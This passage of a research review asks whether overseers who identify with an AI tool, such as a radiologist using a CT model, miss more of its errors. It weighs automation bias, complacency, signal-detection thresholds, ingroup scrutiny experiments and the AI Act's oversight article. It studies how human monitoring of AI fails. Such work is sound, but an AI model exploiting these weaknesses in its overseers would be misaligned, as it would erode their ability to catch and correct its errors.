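Both of these literatures concern failures that people can already see, while research on persuasion examines how carefully people read in the first place. Mackie, Worth and Asuncion (1990) ran two studies in which students were more persuaded by a student from their own university than by one from another, for instance on whether colleges should stop using the SAT in admissions. Mackie and her colleagues argued that participants had examined the ingroup's message more thoroughly and accepted it because its arguments were strong, rather than merely deferring to their own group. If so, weak arguments from one's own side should persuade less, and an overseer who identifies with an AI should be better at spotting a badly supported answer.

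However, Mackie and colleagues concluded in 1992 that people weigh the ingroup's arguments closely only when they don't know its position beforehand; otherwise they tend to accept it without much scrutiny (cited in Wyer, 2010, *Selective Self-Categorization*). The CT tool shows a number first and offers no argument, which is the arrangement most likely to produce deference. A system that set out its evidence before its conclusion might have the opposite effect on the same radiologist. Even then, close reading helps only if wrong answers come with worse arguments, and an AI can give a fluent, detailed argument for a wrong answer.

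Wyer's own experiment supports Spears's point that the identity has to be relevant to the question. She gave 95 American students a message from their own political party or the opposing one. The students moved towards their own party's position on legalising euthanasia, whichever side it took, but the party made no difference to their views on lengthening college degrees from four years to five. But all the messages were strong, so the experiment cannot show whether the students examined their own party's arguments or just followed the party.

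### Speaking up

The best field evidence for the scrutiny view concerns employee voice, the suggestions and concerns that employees raise voluntarily. *Relationship between organizational identification and employee voice* found a link between identification and voice, but its strength varied with how researchers measured them and with common method variance, the distortion that can arise when, for example, the same employee answers both questionnaires. Employees who love their firm may also describe themselves as outspoken because they like to think of themselves that way.

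Jung and Choi (2025), in *Voices of Loyal Members*, avoided this problem by having peers rate how much people spoke up. They measured identification among 442 cadets at a South Korean military institute, using six statements like those in Ashforth and Mael's questionnaire. About two weeks later, a randomly chosen peer rated each cadet. Cadets who scored one standard deviation higher on identification were rated 0.28 standard deviations higher on speaking up, after controlling for their relations with commanders and how supported they felt. Cadets who spoke up more also received better appraisals from supervisors, but only if they identified strongly. An overseer who identifies strongly may therefore have less to fear from complaining, because her superiors believe she means well.

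Still, the peers rated whether a cadet made recommendations, voiced differing opinions and suggested new methods. Reporting that something has gone wrong is a different act. Researchers call it prohibitive voice, and they call proposing improvements promotive voice. *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (2017) found that promotive voice was associated with higher job performance and prohibitive voice with lower. Jung and Choi cite another meta-analysis in which identification predicted both forms, so the distinction does not refute the argument. But they also note Packer's view that strong identifiers may keep an uneasy silence until a problem has grown serious. For example, a radiologist might not speak up until the tool has missed ten bleeds, which would be too late for the first nine patients.

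### What defenders of the loyalty view can answer

Most of this evidence concerns people who already know that something is wrong. The essays were full of mistakes, the therapist's faults were on the page, and a dissenter must first have seen the norm do harm. None of it shows that a radiologist who identifies with an AI tool is more likely to notice a faint bright patch. Mackie's work on careful reading is a partial exception, but it concerns arguments and measured attitudes. A defender of the scrutiny view can reply that someone who dreads a black sheep will look for one. That assumption is reasonable, but these experiments did not test it.

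The second answer is that people may judge someone harshly without correcting him. In *Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (Rullo, Presaghi and Livi, 2015), 49 students played a reaction-time game at computers in groups of four. The winner of each round chose how loud a noise the loser would hear, and the experimenters asked everyone to stay below level 8. One opponent, simulated by the computer, kept breaking this rule. Students disapproved of him more when they were told he was from their own field of study (7.7 against 6.8 on the scale of disapproval), but they did not punish him more (an average noise level of 5.25, against 5.50 for the outsider). How strongly they identified with their field made no difference to either result.

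The game was a hard test for the scrutiny view because players could punish a rule-breaker in kind only by breaking the rule themselves. Overriding a CT tool normally breaks no rule. In other settings, people do act on their disapproval. *The black sheep effect*, which extends the question to robots, cites research in which people punished unfair bargaining more severely when the offender was from their own group. People probably act on their harsher judgments when their group approves of the action. In a department that treats overrides as a sign of poor teamwork, a radiologist may think badly of the tool and still sign off its results.

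### When the two views predict opposite results

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let p be the probability, in the overseer's mind, that an output is wrong. Flagging a correct output costs F, such as the time for a second reading, and letting an error through costs H, the harm to the patient. A detached overseer should flag when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, or in other words when p is greater than F/(F + H). Identification can add two further costs. E is the discomfort of exposing a real error by a tool she regards as hers, and G is what she suffers when an error gets through and damages a group she cares about. She will then flag when

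p > F / (F + H + G − E)

provided that H + G is larger than E. If F is 1 and H is 4, a detached overseer flags anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Adding a G of 5 lowers this to 10%, while adding an E of 3 instead raises it to 50%. In these terms, the loyalty view is that E usually outweighs G, and the scrutiny view is that G can outweigh E.

What the group values affects both costs. In a department that prides itself on accuracy, missing a bleed is a disgrace and catching one earns respect, so G is high and E is low. If the department prides itself on speed, or on having adopted AI before its rivals, exposing the tool's errors is more embarrassing than missing them.

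What she identifies with matters for the same reason. Attachment to the tool itself raises E. Attachment to the hospital or to her profession raises G instead, though it can also raise E if the hospital has staked its reputation on the tool. Loyalty to a smaller group can also be a problem because, as Bingley and colleagues point out, subgroups may have goals that hamper the wider group's. Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues (2021) report a "Deviant Ingroup Protection effect" in *Collective deviance* when people judge groups within a larger category. If the whole imaging team comes under suspicion within the hospital, its members might unite to defend the tool.

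The incentive to flag an error also depends on how obvious the error is. A surgeon will probably discover a glaring miss the next morning, so staying silent doesn't protect the radiologist, and having approved the scan makes things worse. A missed faint patch, however, may never be discovered. This would explain why, across four experiments in *Retributive reactions to suspected offenders* (2006), people reacted more harshly to ingroup suspects than to outgroup suspects when guilt was certain, but more leniently when it was uncertain. Lewis and Sherman likewise expected readers to inflate the grade of a slightly bad essay by a member of their own group.

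The black sheep effect is strongest for glaring errors, which is a problem for the scrutiny view because nearly everyone flags those anyway. For such errors, the effect would help mostly after flagging, such as by making overseers more likely to file the ten-minute report or press the vendor for a fix. To raise the catch rate on ambiguous errors, identification would have to make overseers search more carefully or flag on less evidence.

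| Situation | Loyalty view | Scrutiny view |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious error; overseer identifies with a group that prizes accuracy | Catch rate about the same, fewer formal reports | Catch rate about the same, more formal reports |
| Ambiguous error; overseer identifies with a group that prizes accuracy | Lower catch rate | Higher catch rate, if concern for the group makes her search harder or flag sooner |
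| Ambiguous error; overseer identifies with the tool itself | Lower catch rate | No increase, and perhaps a decrease |
| Ambiguous error; group prizes speed or faith in the tool | Lower catch rate | No increase, and perhaps a decrease |

The views therefore conflict most sharply over ambiguous errors in groups that care about being right. Even there, a higher catch rate could come from either a lower threshold for flagging or more careful reading. The hypothetical overseer A caught 24 of 40 errors and raised 16 false alarms on 160 correct outputs. If concern for the group lowers her threshold by half a standard deviation, she will catch about 31 errors but raise about 35 false alarms. If it instead makes her read more carefully, so that her sensitivity rises by the same amount and her false alarms stay at 16, she will also catch about 31. A department could sustain the more careful reading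 indefinitely, but with the lower threshold, colleagues would have to recheck twice as many good scans and may soon stop taking her flags seriously.

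## The case that overseers miss errors for reasons other than identification

On the reliance view, the radiologist may well be attached to the CT tool, but that is not why she missed the bleed. A temporary replacement who felt nothing for the tool would have missed the bleed too. Both have watched the tool get hundreds of scans right, have patients waiting, and see its answer before forming their own. If those facts are enough to explain the miss, we don't need identification to explain it.

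*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that researchers distinguish when people work with machines. Errors of commission occur when people follow wrong advice, as when a radiologist drops her suspicion of a bright patch because the tool gives it a 3% probability. Errors of omission occur when people miss a problem the system did not point out, as when she never looks at a region the tool left unmarked. Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a system less closely because it is usually right. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training alone does not prevent the errors.

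### Why people check a reliable system less

Checking takes time, and a better system leaves fewer errors to find. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to read a scan fully, and the tool misses a bleed in one of every 200 scans it marks as clear. She then has to read for about 17 hours, on average, to come across a single miss, which she might not spot anyway. If the vendor halves the error rate, she has to read for about 33 hours. A missed bleed can kill, so the extra reading may be worthwhile. But the next scan is almost certainly fine, and somebody is waiting for her to finish.

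Her expectations also affect what she does with the scans she reads. If she believes errors are rare, a faint patch is more likely to be an artefact, and she is right to want more evidence before flagging it. Signal detection theory says how much more. Let e be the share of outputs that she believes are wrong, and let F and H be the costs of a false alarm and a missed error, as before. The flagging threshold that minimises her expected costs is

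c = ln[((1 − e) / e) × (F / H)] / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the results for an overseer with a d′ of 1.53, the sensitivity of the hypothetical overseers A and B, who thinks a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm.

| Share of outputs she believes are wrong | Best threshold (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00 | 78% | 22% |
| 10% | 0.53 | 59% | 10% |
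| 5% | 1.02 | 40% | 4% |
| 2% | 1.64 | 19% | 1% |

The middle rows are almost exactly A and B. B caught 40% of the errors and A caught 60%. The gap could come from B's attachment to the AI, as the loyalty view holds, or from A expecting one output in ten to be wrong and B expecting one in twenty. In the example, one in five was wrong, so both overestimated the AI. Both explanations predict the same pattern of flags, so the pattern isn't evidence of loyalty unless the researcher also knows what error rate each overseer expected.

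Rare errors may also be harder to recognise. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this observation to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A radiologist who has read few scans unaided in two years may have become worse at seeing bleeds, in which case her sensitivity falls too. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. It reports that experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. It is a position paper about oversight in general, but none of these mechanisms depends on the programmer liking the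 agent.

Overseers who see the AI's answer before making up their own minds are also more likely to agree with it, an effect called anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 aviation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which participants followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. It also describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. In a study of 40 clinicians looking for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

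### Judging what an AI got wrong

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest recent dataset, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. They answered 3,957 questions with known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from the AI model Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. In a third condition, another model, Gemini, split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

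| Type of help | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Change where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed because a loss and a gain nearly cancelled out. Sonnet alone got about 35% of the questions wrong. Raters' accuracy fell 16 points on those questions, which lowered their overall accuracy by 5.6 points, and rose 7.3 points on the rest, which raised it by 4.8. On unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Raters therefore flagged fewer plans of both kinds, as they would if they had raised their threshold for calling a plan unsafe.

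The raters saw the candidates in random order and did not know which one Sonnet preferred, so they were not simply deferring to its choice. Yet when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, those who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying by AI models and 16% of the time on a set about emotional conversations, which is worse than picking at random. Perhaps the wrong answers came with more persuasive rationales, or the questions that misled Sonnet also mislead people. Neither explanation involves loyalty to the model, and the second doesn't involve reliance on it either.

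Shi and colleagues call these observational comparisons and do not claim that the help caused the changes. They recruited people for each condition separately, and their records do not establish that assignment was random. Accuracy was 26.3 points lower with candidate answers on one set of factual questions, but the assistant could not search the web for that set, and some of the people working alone may have done so. The study also classed questions as "model wrong" based on the model's answers in a separate test, which did not always match the advice that raters saw. Still, the study advertised $15 for an estimated hour's work, so if the help did lower accuracy, it probably did so without the kind of attachment that takes two years to form.

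Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used random assignment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants were physicians and final-year medical students, with students making up 37.5% of the sample. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but set its advice to be right 90% of the time for the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and never for the last ten. Half of the participants saw the advice before answering. The others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer, a technique known as cognitive forcing.

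Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the AI's advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Anyone who had worked this out could have scored 100% by reversing the AI's recommendations. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes.

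Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help. In the last block, people who had to do so scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their initial answers had not become reliably worse. They lost accuracy afterwards, when they judged that the AI knew better and gave up correct answers for its wrong ones. Their confidence in their initial answers fell from block to block, even though those answers were about as accurate as before. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants questioned themselves when they should have questioned the system.

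This is very close to what Turner expected of people whose own group contradicts them, except that these participants had only just encountered the tool. A claimed accuracy of 96% seems to have been enough to make them doubt what they heard. In the last block, the researchers also paired each heart sound with a picture from a different recording, which complicates the result. But participants gave their initial answers with the same mismatched pictures, so the mismatch alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

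In the first block, participants were 81% accurate, below the AI's own 90%, so they lost accuracy by overruling good advice. In a *JAMA* article covered by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue more generally that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, people who step in to correct it will probably make the results worse. If they are right, an overseer of a very good tool can catch few of its errors and still be using it sensibly, which makes a low catch rate even weaker evidence of attachment.

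### When assistance helps people find problems

If reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, people should do better when checking is easy. An experiment with court files supports this. In Los Angeles, a company that has bought someone's debt can ask the court to rule in its favor because the debtor never responded, which is called a default judgment. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that marks whether each requirement is satisfied and cites the supporting lines or tables in the case file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and had each review 12 cases.

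Students with the assistant were right about 6% more often and worked about 26% faster. They correctly rejected nine of the 11 cases (82%) with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, compared with eight (73%) for students working alone. For defects that should have reduced the amount awarded, the figures were 17 of 18 (94%) and 11 of 18 (61%). Both comparisons rest on few cases, though the second difference is more impressive. Students with the assistant also wrongly rejected fewer cases for the first kind of defect, so they had not merely become stricter.

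These results contradict those of Shi and colleagues less directly than they may seem to. The students were looking for defects in the debt buyers' paperwork, and the assistant helped because it was usually right about them. When it was wrong, some students followed it on points that students working alone had judged correctly, but the students caught most of its mistakes. Its citations may have helped them do so. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. Here, students could check a highlighted line in seconds instead of searching 55 pages for the date of someone's last payment.

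However, no group of students used the assistant without its citations, so the experiment cannot isolate the citations' effect. The time limit may also have contributed to missed defects. Each student had ten minutes per case, after which the website recorded any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a slow student working alone could have missed a defect by running out of time. That would also fit the reliance view, since time and effort are part of it, but it would be weaker evidence of how people treat an AI's advice.

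### Deferring to an outsider

The loyalty view seems to predict that people will go easier on a colleague's mistake than on a machine's. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested something like this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to a five-part exercise, with every part already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers deliberately made this grade wrong. Some teachers saw answers that deserved an 8, and others saw answers that deserved a 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest read that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

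When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' grades were 1.39 points away from the fair grade when the proposal came from a colleague and 1.59 when it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers; the unadjusted difference is about 14%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no reliable difference.

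The teachers therefore deferred more to the machine than to the fellow teacher, at least when it was harsh. Yet they were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, averaging −1.03 on a willingness scale from −5 to +5. On the reliance view, they may have expected a computer to be good at adding up marks, whatever they felt about it. The result also fits the scrutiny view, if the teachers were being stricter with one of their own. The experiment can't show which reading is right because it did not measure how close the teachers felt to the imaginary colleague.

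Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able the teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is the weakest part of the study. Teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own grade, so they may have adjusted the rating to justify the grade. The paper is also inconsistent on whether teachers in the harsh case thought the AI was more or less able than the colleague. The evidence for the difference in grading comes from random assignment and does not depend on these ratings, but the explanation for the difference is still open.

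An AI can also influence what people pay attention to even if they don't see it as a teammate. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 69 people in 20 teams of three or four spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over video calls. Every five to seven minutes, an "AI Puzzle Master", which was actually a series of recordings, offered a hint. For half of the teams, the hints were irrelevant or misleading. Teams talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned than they otherwise would have. Yet 77% of participants did not consider it a member of the team, and they generally did not trust it. Where the voice was robotic and unhelpful, participants' pronouns suggested that they had drawn closer together, which Riedl and colleagues interpret as a team uniting against an outsider.

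A tool's mark on the left side of a CT scan could similarly draw a radiologist's eyes to the left and leave less time for the right, whether she thinks of the tool as a colleague or a nuisance. She would then fail at the looking step without having trusted the tool. But the puzzle study measured conversation, not how many hints the teams recognized as misleading. The teams also expected hints, so it made sense to discuss them. And to show that seeing the voice as a teammate makes no difference, one would need to know whether it steered the minority who saw it that way more than it steered the rest.

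### Automation bias in the AI Act

European lawmakers have built part of the reliance view into the AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Paragraph 4(b), which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, adds that they must be able to stay aware that people may rely on a system's output automatically or too heavily. The Act calls this automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as the CT tool does. The list does not mention how overseers feel about the system or whom they see as on their side.

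The wording of Article 14 has not changed since the Act was adopted, according to an unofficial guide to *Article 14* that checks it against the official text, but its effective date has. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not yet require providers of high-risk systems to comply with Article 14.

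When the AI Act's requirement on automation bias does apply, it may achieve less than its wording suggests. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that the Act requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but does not adequately address design and context as causes of it. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training alone does not prevent these errors, a warning in the manual will not much help a radiologist who has nine seconds per image and sees the tool's answer first. Her department could give her more time. It could also hide the tool's answer until she has recorded her own, although the heart-sound experiment gives little reason to expect that hiding it would be enough.

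### What identification could still add

These experiments make it hard to argue that overseers miss an AI's errors only when they identify with it. People who had only just met a system, or who regarded it as an outsider, deferred to it or let it direct their attention. But identification could still make overseers miss more errors, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though people who have never smoked also get it. To rule that out, researchers would have to measure identification and find that overseers who identify more with an AI catch just as many of its errors. Schlicker, Shi, Goulas, Worledge and their colleagues report no such measure. They could not have found much with one anyway, because hardly anybody would have scored high after a single session with an unfamiliar tool.

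In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, participants' scores averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. With only ten recordings per person, luck alone would produce a spread of about 16 points. Removing that leaves a large spread, roughly 20 points, from real differences between people. Adjusting for experience and self-rated skill at listening to hearts did not change the study's conclusions. Some participants may have trusted the claimed 96% more, or cared less about an experiment with no patients. In a hospital, people could also differ in their attachment to the tool, and in more practical ways, such as whether their pay depends on its output or whether anyone will hold them to account for a miss.

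Measuring trust would not settle the question either, because identification might work by raising trust. Suppose one radiologist trusts the tool because she has followed its record, and another because she thinks of it as "ours". Both rate their trust the same on a five-point scale and miss the same bleeds. A researcher who controlled for trust would find no remaining effect of identification, even though it was the source of the second radiologist's trust. The two should start to behave differently only when the tool gets worse. The first then has a reason to trust it less, while the second may blame the scanner, as the loyalty view predicts, or judge the tool more harshly for letting the department down, as the scrutiny view predicts. Schlicker and colleagues built a tool that got worse while people used it, but their participants had not spent years thinking of it as their own.

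## Do people take an AI into their group, and does it change which answers they accept?

Laboratory studies cannot reproduce the attachment people may form to an AI over years of working with it, so researchers have tried to create a weaker one within an hour. For example, they have told people that a machine is on their team, that they will share its results, or that it comes from their own university.

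### A team label and a shared evaluation

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 college students to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a map and a quart of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. Each student then discussed the items with a computer that had its own ranking, before making a final ranking. The computer's ranking was made by reordering the student's according to the same rule each time (an item the student ranked second, for example, was ranked fifth), so it differed from every student's by the same amount.

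The researchers varied the team label and the method of evaluation separately. They told half of the students that they belonged to the "blue team" with a teammate called the "blue computer", and told the others that each was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". They also told half that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the others that only their own work would count. The label resembles the bare grouping in the minimal group experiments, which left out forms of interdependence such as shared evaluation.

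The table gives F-values, which compare the difference between conditions with the ordinary variation among students. Chance alone tends to produce an F of about 1, and here an F above about 4 is statistically significant by the conventional test.

| Measure | Team label | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling part of a team with the computer | 0.88 | 12.46 |
| Feeling similar to the computer | 0.02 | 10.64 |
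| Seeing oneself as cooperative | 0.02 | 27.90 |
| Openness to the computer's influence | 0.02 | 14.34 |
| Judging its information to be good | 0.96 | 8.62 |
| Finding its information friendly | 0.62 | 4.92 |
| Moving towards its ranking | 0.23 | 10.80 |

Only the shared evaluation had an effect. Students who expected one felt more like part of a team and moved further towards the computer's ranking, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations assuming equal group sizes. On this evidence, a hospital is more likely to create a team feeling by paying radiologists for the scans they and the CT tool clear together than by giving the tool a name.

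The experiment does not establish that the feeling caused the conformity, though. Someone who expects a joint mark may move towards the computer's answer because she thinks agreement will look better, even if she dislikes the computer. The researchers also did not measure the quality of the final rankings. They counted students as conforming whether the suggestions they adopted were sensible or foolish, so the result is not direct evidence about catching errors.

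The null result for the label is also less solid than Nass and colleagues suggest. They point out that every F-value for it is below 1, but some of the seven measures share questionnaire items, so the tests are not independent. With 28 students on each side of the comparison, the study would have missed an effect of half a standard deviation more than half the time. A label had also worked between people. David Wilder's participants wore badges with a team name and were more influenced by messages from supposed teammates. Nass and colleagues wonder whether a label works only when it makes people feel they depend on each other.

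### An ingroup robot that is often wrong

Two experiments with robots more closely resemble oversight, because the robots' answers were either right or wrong. In *The black sheep effect*, Steain, Stanton and Stevens (2019) had Australian psychology students play the shell game, tracking a white circle hidden under one of three cups as the cups were shuffled. The student named a cup, a humanoid robot either agreed or proposed another, and the student gave a final answer. "Psyc Bot" supposedly ran an algorithm written by psychologists at the students' university, and "Eng Bot" supposedly ran one written by engineers in Cape Town. An experimenter in the next room actually controlled both.

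In the first experiment, 18 students played with both robots at once. They liked Psyc Bot, their own university's robot, better. Fifteen of the 18 chose it for a further task, and they chose it 33 of the 45 times somebody had to restart the game. They also placed their chairs about 14 cm closer to it, though that difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. But they were no more likely to switch to its answer when it disagreed with them (p = 0.69). If belonging to the group made Psyc Bot more persuasive, the effect was too small to detect with 18 people.

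Agreement between the robots made a much bigger difference. On hard rounds, students switched 54% of the time when both robots proposed the same rival answer, and never when the robots proposed different rival answers. The students had heard that the two algorithms came from different sources, so they could reasonably count them as two opinions. An overseer who sees two AI products agree may also count them as two opinions, without knowing that both run on the same underlying model.

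The second experiment, with 72 students, compared accurate robots, which gave the correct answer 90% of the time, with inaccurate ones, which did so 70% of the time. Each student now faced one robot at a time. The researchers also varied posture, with some robots crossing their arms and looking away, but this made no difference.

The inaccurate Eng Bot persuaded students less often than the accurate one did (p = 0.029). For Psyc Bot, accuracy had no reliable effect on how often students accepted its answers. Yet the paper reports that students rated an inaccurate Psyc Bot below an inaccurate Eng Bot on intelligence, trustworthiness and several other qualities. Taken at face value, these results mean that students judged their own group's inaccurate robot more harshly but still accepted its answers about as often as an accurate one's. A radiologist who behaved this way would criticise the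 CT tool and still sign off its results. Her questionnaire answers would seem to support the scrutiny view, while a log of her decisions would seem to support the loyalty view.

The design makes it hard to be confident in either half. Every student had one accurate and one inaccurate robot, so those who met a weak Psyc Bot always had a strong Eng Bot to compare it with. If students had simply preferred whichever robot was more accurate, regardless of its university, the paper's main tests would probably have come out significant too. The distances at which students placed their chairs illustrate the problem. The paper gives two of the figures below, and the other two follow from its overall averages if half of the students met each combination:

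| Robot | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Psyc Bot (own university) | about 147 cm | 151 cm |
| Eng Bot (other university) | 134 cm | about 144 cm |

The paper compares the weak ingroup robot (151 cm) with the strong outgroup one (134 cm). The fair comparison is between the two weak robots, at 151 cm and 144 cm. With about 36 students on each side and a spread of about 30 cm, that 7 cm gap could easily be chance. Students also kept further from their own robot when it was accurate, whereas the black sheep effect in human groups involves favouring good members as well as punishing bad ones. In the first experiment, students had sat closer to Psyc Bot. The researchers did not ask whether students felt any affiliation with their university or with psychology, and many may have felt little.

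Accuracy had a reliable effect on acceptance of Eng Bot's answers but not Psyc Bot's, which does not show that the two effects reliably differ. The paper also contains numerical errors, such as reporting 18 men and 62 women among 72 participants.

Steain and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty. Students never learned which rounds they or the robots had got right, so to them an inaccurate robot was one that disagreed with them more. They may have resented being contradicted by a robot from their own side and never noticed that it was bad at the game. The radiologist, by contrast, hears about some of the tool's misses when a later scan shows the bleed.

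The paper also reports a single switching rate that combines catches and false alarms, so readers cannot calculate d′ or c. Even separate rates would have been unreliable, because a robot that is right 90% of the time makes only about two mistakes in 20 rounds.

### Favouring a machine without believing it

Evidence that people accept machines as members of their group is easier to find in studies of how they treat the machines. Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, put 81 students into teams of two people and two robots, which competed at guessing prices. After each round, a member of the winning team assigned each of the eight players a burst of noise at a different volume. The experimenters told participants that the noise was about as unpleasant for robots as for people. Participants gave softer noise to their own robots than to the people on the other team.

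Some of the robots were humanoid and spoke, while others were wheeled discs, built on the body of a robot vacuum cleaner, that only beeped. Participants spared both kinds of robot teammate at the expense of human opponents, with no reliable difference between the two, so people seem to favor robot teammates even when they don't look human. Participants also rated how much they felt part of a group with each player on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.4 for human teammates, 4.5 for robot teammates and 3.7 for human opponents. The discs alone averaged 4.1.

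That is some reason to think the CT tool could become a minor member of "us". But each team's guess was the average of its members' guesses, so the people and the machines shared a result. Fraune built the game this way because interdependence matters to teams, and interdependence is also what worked for Nass and colleagues. The rules also forced players to rank all eight for punishment, and putting their own team last is an obvious way to do that. Nobody could see which teammate had made which guess, so players had no individual answers to accept or reject.

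In two studies reported in *Social identity in trusting artificial intelligence agents* (Sun, Xu and Xu, 2024), people also trusted AI agents from their own group more than those from another group. Each study had 160 participants, one in a Chinese laboratory and the other online in the United States. Both used a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to give another and hopes for a fair return. Participants also trusted humanlike agents more than others, and in the American study a sense of emotional connection helped to explain the trust. *Would You Like to Play with Me?* (Häring, Kuchenbrandt and André) describes an earlier card game with 38 people and two robots. According to Steain and colleagues, participants cooperated more with the robot whose programmers shared their nationality. However, a person who hands over money relies on the other player's fairness, while a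 radiologist who accepts a tool's 3% probability of haemorrhage relies on its accuracy, and confidence in one doesn't imply confidence in the other.

Even when people take an AI into the group, they seem to accept it less fully than they would a person. In *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*, 67 pairs of people did two work-like tasks, with a third teammate joining for the second. People identified less with their team when the newcomer was an AI than when it was another person, and those with an AI identified less with it than with their human teammate. The experiment allowed twenty minutes for an attachment to form, which is short but about as long as in most of the other experiments. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in the review *AI-teaming*, likewise find that adding an AI teammate often reduces trust, communication and coordination.

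Whether people feel they are on a team with a machine may also depend on how much it does on its own. The 94 participants in *Is it me or is it us* felt most like a team with an agent that had partial autonomy, and less so when it had none or a great deal. A tool that marks regions on a scan but leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist has partial autonomy. It should feel more like a teammate than a tool that only displays the image or one that files the report by itself.

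An AI can also be persuasive because it is on nobody's side. *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection* describes an experiment in which 284 people checked political claims and could choose their sources. They preferred an AI to a supporter of the opposing party by 0.47 standard deviations and to a supporter of their own party by 0.23, even though they recognised that the sources were equally competent. Group membership can have a stronger effect when the sources are all people. In *Copy the In-group*, 540 adults played an online learning game in arbitrary groups and copied members of their own group, even against their impressions of who was reliable.

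People may choose a source without accepting its answers, and they have reason to distrust partisans in fact-checking. Still, the preference for AI is consistent with the behaviour of the Greek teachers who deferred more to a computer's harsh grade than to a colleague's. If people can defer this much to outsiders, an overseer may accept an AI's wrong answers simply because they regard it as neutral. Making the AI seem less like a teammate might then leave the share of errors caught unchanged, or even lower it.

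### Whether trust comes first

People may come to see an AI as one of them because they already trust it. The loyalty view assumes the opposite order, in which people first see the AI as one of them and then trust it too much. Oberhofer (2025), in *I Trust You So You are Part of Our Team*, observed 18 teams of three people and one social robot. Trust within the group seemed to encourage trust in the robot. People who trusted the robot saw its actions as better for the group, which led them to see it as part of the ingroup. If the same is true of the radiologist, she would have begun to say "we" because the tool had been right for two years.

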